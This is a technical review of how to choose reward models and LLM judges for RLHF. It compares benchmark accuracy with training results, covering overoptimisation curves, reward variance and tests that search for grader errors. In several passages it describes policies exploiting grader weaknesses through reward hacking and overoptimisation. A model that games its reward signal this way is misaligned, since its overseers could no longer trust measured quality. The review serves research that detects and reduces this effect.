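$$\text{share of possible gain} = \frac{J(\pi_{\text{grader}}) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{true}}) - J(\pi_0)}$$

J is a policy's average true reward, and π₀ is the starting policy. If the starting policy averages 1.0, training on the true reward lifts it to 3.0 and training on the grader lifts it to 2.5, the share is 0.75. (The paper calls this a measure of "regret", although a higher value means a better policy.)

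They optimised with best-of-n, using 1,280 answers per prompt, and with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. Accuracy had a Spearman correlation, which compares two rank orders on a scale from −1 to 1, of 0.75 with the best-of-n results and 0.61 with the PPO results. The Kendall correlations were 0.66 and 0.47, which imply that the more accurate of two graders produced the better policy about 83% of the time with best-of-n and 73% with PPO.

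The PPO correlation of 0.61 is uncertain, because an appendix table lists 0.48 for the same ten graders at the same setting. With a moderate penalty for drifting from the starting policy (a KL penalty), the correlation rose to 0.67.

Wen and colleagues also worked out how accuracy should relate to the outcome if a grader's errors were pure noise, as in the regressional Goodhart effect. With normally distributed quality and noise, their integral simplifies to

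$$\text{true gain per point of grader score} = \sin^2\!\big(\pi(a - \tfrac{1}{2})\big)$$

where a is the grader's accuracy on random pairs of answers. A grader with 70% accuracy would pass on 0.35 points of true reward for each point of its own score, one with 80% would pass on 0.65, and one with 90% would pass on 0.90. In the best-of-n experiment, some graders fell well off this curve, and graders with similar accuracy led to quite different amounts of overoptimisation. That is notable because swapping labels at random is about as close to pure noise as an experimenter can get. Real graders also have systematic biases, which should make accuracy less informative still.

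*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li et al., 2024) used real graders and human voters. The researchers used each of nine popular reward models that ranked high on RewardBench to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with direct preference optimization (DPO). In DPO, the grader labels pairs of answers before training, and the policy learns to favour the better answer in each pair. The grader does not score what the policy writes later. The starting model wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. The answer the grader scored highest became the better answer in the pair, and an answer of random rank became the worse one.

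Visitors to Chatbot Arena then compared the nine policies with each other and with three unmodified Llama models, casting 12,190 votes over six days in September 2024. The table shows the results for the five graders whose RewardBench scores appear in earlier sections.

| Grader used for training | RewardBench | Policy's Arena score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 88.3 | 1216 | 1206–1226 |
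| InternLM2-20B | 90.2 | 1173 | 1163–1182 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 92.0 | 1172 | 1163–1180 |
| Skywork 8B | 92.5 | 1176 | 1166–1185 |
| Skywork 27B | 93.8 | 1173 | 1163–1182 |
| None (starting model) | | 1178 | 1168–1187 |

The last four graders produced policies that scored no higher than the model they started from. All of these intervals overlap, so the training probably did little harm, but it brought no improvement voters could detect. Four of the nine policies clearly beat the starting model, with scores from 1200 to 1216, and one was in between at 1189. The best policy's 38-point lead means it would win about 55% of votes against the starting model.

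Across all nine graders, the correlation between RewardBench score and Arena score was negative. In late 2024, picking the grader with the highest RewardBench score would have given a worse result than picking one of the nine at random. Size was no better a predictor. InternLM's 7-billion-parameter grader produced a policy that scored 1204, while its 20-billion-parameter grader produced one that scored 1173.

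This result is weaker than it looks because each grader was used in only one training run, and four of the policies practically tied. Some of the researchers had also helped to build the two Athene graders, which came first and second. Voters didn't know which model they were judging, so favouritism is unlikely, but a grader that matches Arena voters' preferences has an advantage when those voters decide the outcome.

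The same paper introduced a replacement benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which combines 16,038 Arena votes with questions that have checkable answers. Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between PPE and the Arena results. With nine graders, a 95% interval for that correlation is about 0.2 to 0.95, and they compared dozens of possible measures before arriving at it. They still made one useful observation, that a grader's accuracy in its weakest categories predicted the Arena results better than its average accuracy did, perhaps because a policy in training can exploit a weakness in any one domain.

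### Best-of-n follows accuracy, while PPO levels off

The largest current comparison is in the 2025 RewardBench 2 paper. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. A grader's RewardBench 2 score correlated at 0.87 with the average quality of its choices.

That figure depends partly on the model that wrote the answers. The researchers used an early version of Ai2's open model Tulu 3 8B because it was weak enough to get many questions wrong. When they tried stronger models, so many of the 16 answers were right that the choice of grader made little difference. The relationship is therefore likely to be weaker for a team whose policy already does well.

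They then used 17 of the graders to train the same Tulu model with PPO. The starting model averaged 54.1 over nine tests.

| Graders | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to the policy, decent | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Matched, deliberately poor | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
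| Trained on other prompts only | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

The deliberately poor graders had learned from swapped labels, and the worst of them ruined the policy. But among the nine decent graders that matched the policy, benchmark scores differed by almost 19 points, while results after PPO differed by only 1.2 points. The grader with the lowest benchmark score of the nine, 49.8, trained a slightly better policy than the one with the highest.

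The correlation between RewardBench 2 score and PPO result, calculated from these results, depends heavily on which graders are included. It is 0.72 over all 17 graders, but −0.72 without the three deliberately poor ones. Among the nine matched and decent graders, it is −0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few graders.

The levelling off may partly reflect how the researchers reported results. For each grader, they reported the best intermediate checkpoint across a variety of training settings. This is a fair measure of how good a policy the grader can produce, but it hides any decline later in training. Two graders could therefore have the same best score even if one was much easier to exploit.

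### A grader has to suit the policy

The three graders built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest RewardBench 2 scores in the experiment and made the best choices in best-of-16. But when Malik and colleagues used them for PPO, the policy ended at most 2.3 points above where it started, while the matched graders improved it by about 6. The mismatch between the Llama graders and the Tulu policy seems minor, since they descend from the same base model and differ only in their later training. The two graders trained on other prompts did somewhat better than the Llama graders, but worse than the matched ones.

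The gap remained when the researchers repeated the runs with a weaker penalty for drifting. Other benchmarks would not have helped predict it. The three Llama graders score 88.6 to 89.3 on the first RewardBench, while the nine matched graders score 76.2 to 85.9. The Llama graders also score highest on RM-Bench.

The cause is uncertain. Malik and colleagues show elsewhere in the paper that reward models slightly favour text from their own base model, but nobody has tested whether this explains the PPO results. Those results also come from five mismatched graders and a single policy. They still support the paper's advice to apply a high-ranking grader's recipe to one's own base model and prompts instead of downloading the grader.

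### Accurate graders that teach slowly

Accuracy depends only on the order in which a grader ranks answers, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) analysed the consequences mathematically in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, focusing on reward variance, the variance of a grader's scores over the answers the policy is likely to write.

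In an invented example, a policy answers a prompt in one of four equally likely ways, and two graders score the answers.

| | True quality | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.1 |
| Answer 2 | 2 | 0.51 | 0.6 |
| Answer 3 | 3 | 0.52 | 0.4 |
| Answer 4 | 4 | 0.53 | 0.9 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Reward variance | | 0.000125 | 0.085 |

Grader A ranks the answers perfectly, and grader B swaps answers 2 and 3. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, each step raises an answer's weight in proportion to how far its score exceeds the average. Answer 4's score exceeds the average by 0.015 with grader A and by 0.4 with grader B. In this example, the policy's true quality at first improves at a rate proportional to the covariance between score and quality, which is 0.0125 for A and 0.275 for B. Grader B therefore initially improves the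 policy 22 times as fast as grader A, despite its ranking mistake.

Multiplying all of A's scores by 26 would give them the same variance as B's and make A the better teacher, so Razin and colleagues put all graders on a common scale before comparing them. Rescaling doesn't help if a grader gives very different scores to answers the policy almost never writes and similar scores to the ones it does write. Such a grader can have perfect accuracy and still give the policy almost nothing to learn from.

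Their first theorem puts a lower limit on how long training takes. If V is the average reward variance for the starting policy, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as

$$V^{-1/3}$$

Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises the minimum time tenfold. For a simplified policy with a separate adjustable weight for each answer, they also prove that training with a perfectly accurate grader can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets nearly every pair wrong. The proof relies on an inaccurate grader that happens to give a very high score to one good answer, so it doesn't show that inaccurate graders train models well in general.

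Another of their theorems bears on the mismatch problem. It shows that the best grader depends on the policy, because the same grader may give widely spread scores to one policy's answers and similar scores to another's. They tested this with four public reward models whose RewardBench scores ran from 65.4 to 90.9, and the grader that raised true reward the most varied between policies. The scores given by the 65.4 model had the highest variance for every policy. Policies trained with it gained the most by its own scores, but true reward didn't rise to match. A policy may learn the wrong thing quickly when an inaccurate grader has high variance.

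A more controlled experiment used five reward models that differed in how many of their training pairs came from the policy's own answers. A separate reward model stood in for true reward. The experiment also included another grader that ranked answers exactly as the true reward did but compressed the scores.

| Grader | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
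|---|---|---|---|
| All training pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate grader improved true reward much more slowly than less accurate graders did. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and 0.94 with a simple average of variance and accuracy. Its correlation with accuracy alone was negative, largely because the experiment paired perfect accuracy with low variance.

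The grader trained without any of the policy's own answers is more relevant to choosing by public score. Like this grader's training data, a typical benchmark uses other models' answers, so it would probably rank this grader first of the five trained ones. But the grader was the least accurate of them on the text it would have to grade. Razin and colleagues found that graders of this kind gave poor training results and tended to cause reward hacking.

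*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, September 2026) reports a similar problem with judges that mark answers against a rubric. It compares a judge that gives a true-or-false verdict on each criterion with the same judge giving a rating from 0 to 10. Training used GRPO, which compares several answers to the same prompt (here eight) and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all eight answers get the same score, the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

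With OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, ratings were less accurate than true-or-false verdicts in all four settings tested, but training on them produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons. This is probably because ratings produced fewer ties. Two answers that each meet three of four criteria get the same true-or-false score, even if one only just meets the third. Ratings can separate them, and the policy may learn more from an imperfect distinction than from a tie. With a much smaller judge, ratings were more accurate in most settings, but training on them produced the better policy in only three of eight comparisons.

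Accuracy and training benefit sometimes rose or fell together. Having the judge give its verdict before its explanation was the best choice overall for both. Asking it to check all criteria at once lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings and led to a worse policy in ten of sixteen comparisons.

These differences are small, often around 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 and no larger than the variation between repeated runs. The main policies had under 2 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues also used GPT-OSS-120B both to grade the finished policies and as one of three models whose majority vote decided which verdicts were right. The direction of the result is credible because it fits the theory, but its size could easily differ for a large policy.

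### A case where accuracy matched the order of results

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, found that more accurate graders trained better policies. Their judges decide whether an AI agent has completed a task on an Android phone, such as changing a setting or adding a contact. The benchmark contains 931 recorded attempts with human verdicts. To test whether accuracy on the benchmark carries over to training, they trained a 7-billion-parameter agent with GRPO four times, each time with a different source of reward. One source was a set of hand-written programs that check the phone's state. The other three used the same judge prompt with different language models.

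| Source of reward | Accuracy | Success on easy tasks (best checkpoint) | Success on all tasks (best checkpoint) | Success on all tasks (final checkpoint) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written checks | 94.6% | 54.6% | 36.8% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | 45.4% | 30.2% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 25.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88.8% | 39.9% | 26.4% | 25.9% |

The order of the training results matches the order of accuracy, but four runs can't establish much. If accuracy had no effect, the results would fall into a consistent order one time in twelve. The hand-written checks had an unfair advantage, because they also decided whether the finished agent had succeeded. Without them, the only evidence left is that the most accurate of three judges came first, which would happen by chance one time in three.

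The accuracy figures are uncertain too. They come from the 205 recorded attempts from the training environment, so GPT-5-mini's lead over the other two judges is only seven attempts. The study included only one training run for each source of reward. Its three random seeds were for testing the finished agent, so they don't show how much a repeated training run would differ.

GPT-5.2 and Qwen were equally accurate but made different mistakes. GPT-5.2's success verdicts were correct 93.7% of the time, compared with 80.2% for Qwen's. Qwen therefore rewarded more failed attempts, and the agent trained with it did slightly worse at its best checkpoint. At the final checkpoint the two agents tied on the full set of tasks, so Wang and colleagues call the result suggestive but not conclusive. Rewarding failures is probably worse than missing some successes, since it teaches the agent to repeat the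 failures.

A different kind of error mattered when the judges only marked finished work. Across 30 combinations of prompt and model, how well a judge ranked agents by success rate had a correlation of 0.89 with its accuracy, but no correlation with its precision (the share of its declared successes that were right). A team that chooses one judge for both evaluation and training should therefore check the two types of error separately.

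### Why the findings differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the range of quality in each experiment. Malik and colleagues' 113 graders include some very poor ones, and so do Wen and colleagues' ten, since swapped labels can make a grader arbitrarily bad. Frick and colleagues took all nine of theirs from the top of a leaderboard. A narrow range lowers a correlation even if the underlying relationship is unchanged. If the correlation is r over a wide range of graders, then in a group with only a fraction u of the spread in scores it becomes

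$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

With r at 0.87 and u at one quarter, r' is 0.40. In a sample of nine graders, a true correlation of 0.40 could easily be measured as negative. So the negative result for RewardBench shows that its scores were of little use for choosing among the leading graders, but it doesn't prove that the scores had become misleading.

A narrow range can't explain the levelling off in the PPO experiment, where the nine matched graders had widely different scores. The method of optimisation seems to matter here. Best-of-n uses a grader only to choose among answers the policy already writes. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate grader is always optimal for best-of-n, whatever the spread of the scores it gives. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the answers the judges chose improved on a single answer in all 32 settings, and the average gain grew from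 7.8 points with four answers to 17.2 with forty.

Reinforcement learning also requires the grader's scores to be far enough apart to teach the policy something, and to stay accurate as the policy's outputs change. A benchmark that only checks which answer the grader ranks first measures neither. DPO is somewhere in between, because it changes the policy but uses labels from before the change.

The evidence for testing graders on the policy's own answers is less consistent. Razin and colleagues found that accuracy on those answers matters. But when Wen and colleagues rebuilt their test with answers from the policy, accuracy on it predicted PPO results only slightly better than accuracy on RewardBench's own answers did (0.65 against 0.61), and it predicted best-of-n results worse (0.64 against 0.75). The findings probably differ because Wen and colleagues' ten graders all learned from the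 same pool of answers, so none had a special advantage on the policy's text, whereas Razin and colleagues deliberately varied that advantage. Testing on the policy's own answers should therefore help most when the graders come from different sources, as they do on a public leaderboard.

Wen and colleagues found that how well a test predicts training results depends on the quality of the answers in it. For PPO, the best predictor was accuracy on pairs that compare a very good answer with a middling one. For best-of-n, it was accuracy on pairs of middling and poor answers. PPO pushes the policy towards answers that score very high, so the grader has to judge those correctly. A benchmark whose wrong answers are obviously bad tests an ability that matters less as training goes on.

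### What the invented team can settle with its scores

The team's twenty graders score between 68% and 81% on the public benchmark. The model from the section on selection, with its invented figures for quality, benchmark-specific gain and noise, gives the chance that the higher scorer of any two is really more accurate on new questions:

| Gap in public score | Chance that the higher scorer is more accurate |
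|---|---|
| 0.8 points (leader and runner-up) | 56% |
| 2.5 points | 69% |
| 5 points | 84% |
| 13 points (leader and last place) | 99% |

If the team wanted a grader for best-of-n, it could safely drop the graders near 68%, but it should treat those within two or three points of the leader as tied. The scores would be a less reliable guide if the assistant already answered most prompts well, because the grader's choice of answer would then matter little.

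But the team plans to use reinforcement learning, and for that the public score can rule out graders that are close to guessing. None of the twenty is. The PPO results suggest that all of them may be accurate enough for further differences in accuracy to have little effect. The leader's 13-point advantage over the last grader is therefore not good evidence that it would produce a much better assistant.

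The score also can't show which of two graders from different base models will work better in training. Suppose the assistant starts from one of the team's two base models. Six of the team's own reward models share that base, and the best of them scored 78.5%. The top-scoring grader comes from the other base model, and its 2.5-point lead is weak evidence that it is more accurate. In Malik and colleagues' experiment, a mismatch of this sort hurt training results more than a 19-point difference on the benchmark did. The matched grader is therefore probably the better choice for reinforcement learning. The same reasoning counts against the five downloaded reward models, unless one of them shares the assistant's base model and was trained on similar prompts.

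Benchmark accuracy also isn't enough to choose among the three judge prompts. Training with a judge prompted for ratings may produce a better assistant than training with one prompted for true-or-false verdicts, even if the rating judge gets 77% of the benchmark right and the true-or-false judge gets 79%.

The team can get some of the missing information without training anything. It could take 200 prompts like those it will use in training, sample 16 answers to each from the assistant, and have all twenty graders score the 3,200 answers. After putting the graders on a common scale, it can calculate how much each grader's scores vary within a prompt and how often they tie. The team also needs human labels for some pairs of these answers, because a grader whose scores vary a lot can still be wrong often. It should include pairs in which both answers are good, since those become more common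 as the assistant improves.

The two full training runs in the budget won't settle much by themselves. If the two graders are as close as the nine matched ones were, the resulting assistants will differ by about half a point on average, which is too small a difference to distinguish from chance with one run per grader.

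## Testing graders under optimisation before choosing one

The invented team can afford only two full training runs, so it needs cheaper tests that put some of the same pressure on its graders. An accuracy test can reveal only the errors that its ready-made answers happen to trigger, whereas a test under optimisation searches for answers that the grader overrates. The team can do this in three ways, listed from cheapest to most expensive: pick the top-scoring answer from a large sample, look for answers on which graders disagree, or train a policy for a short time. All three need a trusted measure to stand in for true reward, such as a program that checks answers, careful human marking, or a much stronger judge.

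### The best-of-n curve

In the test that needs the fewest resources, the team samples a large pool of answers to each prompt. The grader picks the best of n answers from the pool, with n set to 1, 4, 16 and so on, and the trusted measure scores each pick. As n grows, selection pressure increases, and an answer the grader overrates is more likely to win.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives a formula for the resulting curve. The researchers replaced human markers with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained graders of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimised against each grader and tracked the 6-billion-parameter model's score as the true reward.

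The formula measures optimisation by how far the policy has moved from where it started. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

Here π₀(y) is the probability that the starting policy writes answer y, π(y) is the new policy's probability, and the average is over the new policy's answers. If the new policy never gives half of the old answers (by probability) and gives the rest twice as often, the divergence is log 2, or 0.69. For best-of-n it is

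$$D_{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the researchers found that

$$\text{true reward} = d\,(a - bd)$$

The constant a sets how fast true reward rises at first, and b sets how fast the grader's errors reduce the gain. The slope is a − 2bd, so the curve peaks at d = a/2b, where the true reward is a²/4b, and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. The researchers attribute b mostly to extremal Goodhart, since optimisation pushes answers outside the range the grader learned from.

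The table shows the curves for two invented graders. Grader A has a = 1.2 and b = 0.4, and grader B has a = 0.9 and b = 0.15. The starting policy's true reward is set to zero.

| n | KL divergence | d | True reward with A | True reward with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 0.87 | 1.13 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 2.13 | 0.74 | 1.24 |
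| 1,024 | 5.93 | 2.44 | 0.55 | 1.30 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | −0.21 | 1.35 |

Grader A peaks at d = 1.5, or about 25 answers, and grader B at d = 3, or about 22,000 answers. A team that tested only best-of-4 would choose A, although B is better with 16 or more answers.

The researchers settled on the formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000. However, all their graders came from one family of models and learned from the same source of labels. The formula also produces a peak whenever b is positive, so a team that fits it to a curve that is still flattening may predict a fall that never happens.

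### When the curve turns down

Whether the best-of-n curve falls depends on the answers with the highest scores. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, rank a policy's answers by the grader's score and average the true quality at each rank. They prove that the curve can turn down only if true quality drops somewhere as the score rises. At n = 64, half of the winning answers come from roughly the top 1% of scores. A grader can therefore be accurate on average over the whole range and still select bad answers at large n.

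In their theory, if a grader's errors are normally distributed and equally large for good and bad answers, taking more samples never makes the picked answers worse. But if extreme errors are common enough, a very high score eventually carries almost no information about quality, and the picked answers become no better than random ones. They can become worse than random if the errors are larger for bad answers than for good ones.

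Gui and colleagues then tested 13 reward models on five tasks, using the 32 answers per prompt published with the PPE benchmark. The top-scoring eighth of answers was worse than average in only six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all on programming problems. With Eurus-RM-7B as the grader, the share of correct programs peaked at best-of-2 and fell 5.9 points by best-of-32. With three other graders, picking by score lowered the share from the start. At best-of-32, it was 17.1 points lower than with a random pick for InternLM2-7B, 16.5 for Starling-7B and 7.6 for Nemotron-4-340B-Reward.

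Bad curves may be rare outside text as well. In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), a study of image generation, accuracy was still rising at n = 32 on most kinds of prompt. On one kind it peaked at n = 20 and then fell by only 0.6 points.

The curve may add less to an accuracy test than its theory suggests. Gui and colleagues used half the prompts to look for a value of n at which to stop, and the other half to check whether stopping there helped. The quality of the top-scoring answers was a slightly better predictor of where stopping would help than ranking accuracy was, but the difference could be chance. Ranking accuracy here means accuracy on the policy's own answers to that kind of task, which public benchmarks seldom measure. The curve also shows the n at which answer quality starts to fall.

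Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call that n the hacking threshold and show how to calculate it from answers that have both a grader score and a trusted score. Their method assumes that the curve has at most one turning point. Gui and colleagues prove that this holds whenever quality has at most one turning point as the rank rises, but the curve may have more if quality does. They also prove that a pool of answers can't rule out a fall at any n larger than the pool.

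### Judges that score well and choose badly

A judge can do much worse than its headline figures suggest, even at n = 4. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts on a 0–100 scale. Across all the answers, its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores, which many teams would accept. But choosing the answer it scored highest captured only 21.0% of the gain that perfect choices would have made over random ones. It picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

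The overall correlation is misleading because 81% of the variation in the reference scores was between prompts. A judge can get a good correlation by giving low scores on prompts that every model answers poorly, but that doesn't help it choose among four answers to the same prompt. The correlation within prompts was 0.27. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores, so two answers to the same prompt tied 67% of the time.

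Easy comparisons can make a judge look better than it is at telling similar answers apart. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer for each prompt, the overall correlation rose to 0.82 and the share of possible gain to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at separating the decent answers. Scoring also achieved 86.7% of the possible gain on 300 items from RewardBench 2, but 31.8% on 512 mathematics problems from PPE. A judge that does well on RewardBench 2 may therefore have trouble separating several similar answers from one policy.

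The evidence is mixed on whether asking the judge to compare answers directly is a good remedy for ties. With two answers per prompt, direct comparison raised the share of possible gain from 21.1% to 61.2%. With four answers and all six comparisons, it lowered the share from 26.2% to 12.3% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 79.8% to 68.6% for GPT-5. The four-answer tests used only 100 and 40 prompts. GPT-5's 79.8% is far from the 21.0% it achieved in the main study, so the measure must depend heavily on the prompts and reference scores. A team should calculate it on its own prompts, with answers from its own policy.

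### A cheaper benchmark that predicts the curve

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, asked which kind of ordinary benchmark best predicts how a grader behaves under this pressure. They first condensed the best-of-n results for each grader into one number, γ (gamma):

$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x) - g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}$$

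Here f is the curve of true reward, g is the curve of the grader's own score, and k is the furthest point tested. Both curves are fitted with the formula d(a − bd). If the area under f is 2.0 and the area between f and g is 0.8, γ is 0.4. A perfect grader would have a γ of 0.

They measured γ for 14 reward models on 500 mathematics problems, with a correct final answer as the true reward. Five of the 14 were process reward models, which score each step of a solution. Each grader scored 1,024 answers to every problem, or 512,000 in all. At that rate, the invented team's twenty graders would need over 10 million scores. The measurement is useful, though, because γ closely tracked how well each grader chose among 64 answers and, somewhat less closely, how good a policy was after PPO training with that grader.

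Kim and colleagues then built 16 benchmarks from the same 500 problems and compared the graders' scores on them with γ. The table shows eight of the benchmarks. In it, r² is the share of the variation in γ that a straight-line fit to the benchmark score explains. Each of the two columns is for answers from a different policy.

| Right answers | Wrong answers | An item's score | r², Mistral 7B policy | r², Llama 3 8B policy |
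|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 by a person | 1 from an unaligned GPT-4 | Right or wrong | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| The same, rewritten by GPT-4o | 1 from an unaligned GPT-4 | Right or wrong | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | 1 from varied models | Right or wrong | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | 1 from GPT-4o in 3 styles | Must beat all 3 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| 1 from GPT-4o in 3 styles | 1 from GPT-4o in 3 styles | Average of 9 pairs | 0.41 | 0.32 |
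| Rewritten by GPT-4o | 9 from varied models | Must beat all 9 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| 3 from varied models | 3 from varied models | Average of 9 pairs | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| 3 from varied models | 3 from varied models | All 3 must beat all 3 | 0.94 | 0.84 |

Scores on the first design, the mathematics part of the original RewardBench, were almost unrelated to γ. One reason is that a grader can score well by preferring short answers. The human solutions skip steps and average 219 tokens (word pieces), while the unaligned GPT-4, a version without preference training, tends to ramble. A small reward model from the OpenAssistant project scored 95.1% on this design, but only 20.2% after GPT-4o rewrote the human solutions at greater length. InternLM2-7B scored almost the same on the original design, at 94.9%. But when each model picked the best of 64 answers from the Mistral policy, InternLM2-7B was right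 on 46.0% of problems and the OpenAssistant model on 26.2%, the lowest of all 14.

InternLM2-7B had the best result of the nine ordinary reward models in that experiment, but it did the most harm on Gui and colleagues' programming problems. A team should therefore draw a separate curve for each kind of task its policy will face.

Wrong answers from different models also help, because one model tends to make the same sorts of mistakes. When Kim and colleagues took all the wrong answers from a single model, r² ranged from 0.50 to 0.75 depending on the model, compared with 0.82 for a mixture. Restyling one answer three ways adds little because the mistake stays the same.

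Under the strictest scoring, a grader passes an item only if it scores all three right answers above all three wrong ones. One overrated wrong answer is enough to fail the item, just as it is enough to win a best-of-n selection. A grader that scored at random would pass 5% of items, because only one of the 20 equally likely ways to split six ranked answers into two groups of three puts all the right answers on top. The 14 graders passed between 8% and 39%.

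Kim and colleagues warn against treating agreement with γ as the goal. With the Mistral policy, the strict design had an r² of 0.94 with γ but only 0.74 with the results of PPO training. Averaging the nine pairs lowered the r² with γ to 0.89 but raised it with PPO to 0.83. They suggest that PPO needs a steady signal more than a perfect ranking. If so, refining a benchmark to match γ as closely as possible would fit it to best-of-n and might make it a worse guide to reinforcement learning, a second-order Goodhart effect.

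The warning is sensible, but there is little evidence for it. Only ten graders were used in PPO with that policy, and the trained policies solved between 26.0% and 30.2% of the problems. With ten graders, the 95% interval around an r² of 0.74 runs from about 0.25 to 0.93, so the two designs could be equally good. The 0.94 may also be slightly inflated, because it is the highest of 16 results on the same graders. The gap between 0.03 and 0.94 is far too large to be explained by either the small sample or the choice of the highest result.

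### Answers on which graders disagree

A best-of-n curve needs trusted scores for thousands of answers, most of which don't help to distinguish the graders. If two graders disagree strongly about a pair of answers, one verdict on that pair shows which of them made the mistake. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, search for such pairs automatically. They rescale every grader's scores to run from 0 to 1. For graders A and B and answers 1 and 2, the size of the disagreement is

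$$\left|\,[s_A(1) - s_A(2)] - [s_B(1) - s_B(2)]\,\right|$$

If A gives the answers 0.9 and 0.4 and B gives them 0.3 and 0.6, the disagreement is |0.5 − (−0.3)|, or 0.8.

Luo and colleagues compared ten reward models on 1,000 rewritten prompts, with five answers to each drawn from a pool of 20 language models. They took the ten largest disagreements for each of the 45 pairs of graders, which gave 450 pairs of answers to label instead of all 10,000. Claude Sonnet 4 decided which answer in each pair was better. In a check on 200 pairs, it agreed with the majority of three human researchers 94.5% of the time.

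| Grader | Agreement with the referee on its disputed items |
|---|---|
| Skywork 27B (first generation) | 91.6% |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 74.8% |
| Skywork 8B (first generation) | 44.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 37.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 24.9% |

The last grader in the table scored lowest of all ten, at 24.9%, although it does much better on RewardBench 2. The *Apertus* project used this grader to align its models. Its score means that it was wrong on about three-quarters of the items where it disagreed most sharply with another grader. On nearly all of these items one grader is right and the other wrong, so the average over the ten has to be about 50%. Such items could be a small fraction of the answers the grader would see in training, so the score doesn't mean that it is usually wrong.

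The ranking was stable when Luo and colleagues repeated the test with new prompts and answers, so it probably isn't noise, but it could still reflect the referee's own preferences. In several of their examples, a Skywork grader scores a short answer higher while the referee favours a fuller one. Luo and colleagues also didn't train any policies, so nobody has shown that this ranking predicts training results better than RewardBench 2 does.

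The method can't find errors that all the graders share. If every candidate overrates a confident tone by the same amount, the difference in the formula is zero. This is a serious gap for anyone choosing from the top of a leaderboard, where most graders have related base models or training data. Adding a very different grader would help, such as a judge from another developer when the other candidates are reward models.

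*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) describes a more expensive search for disagreements, which uses reinforcement learning to train a policy to write answers that one grader scores high and another scores low. The policy can find errors that ordinary models' answers would not reveal, but the team needs a separate training run for each grader it attacks.

### Short training runs

A short run of reinforcement learning tests a grader the way the team will use it. The team trains the policy for a fraction of the planned time, saves checkpoints, and scores fresh answers from each one with the trusted measure. This can catch problems that appear only when the policy changes, like the drift towards long answers that MiniMax saw after correcting its judge.

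A best-of-n curve can't show in advance how far training may safely go. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, reinforcement learning followed a different formula:

$$\text{true reward} = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = e^(a/b − 1). The constants also differ from those for best-of-n, and reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence both to improve the policy and to overoptimise. Many policy changes unrelated to the reward can also add to the divergence. The two methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted true reward against the grader's score, so the grader's score is a better axis than KL divergence for comparing a short reinforcement learning run with a best-of-n curve.

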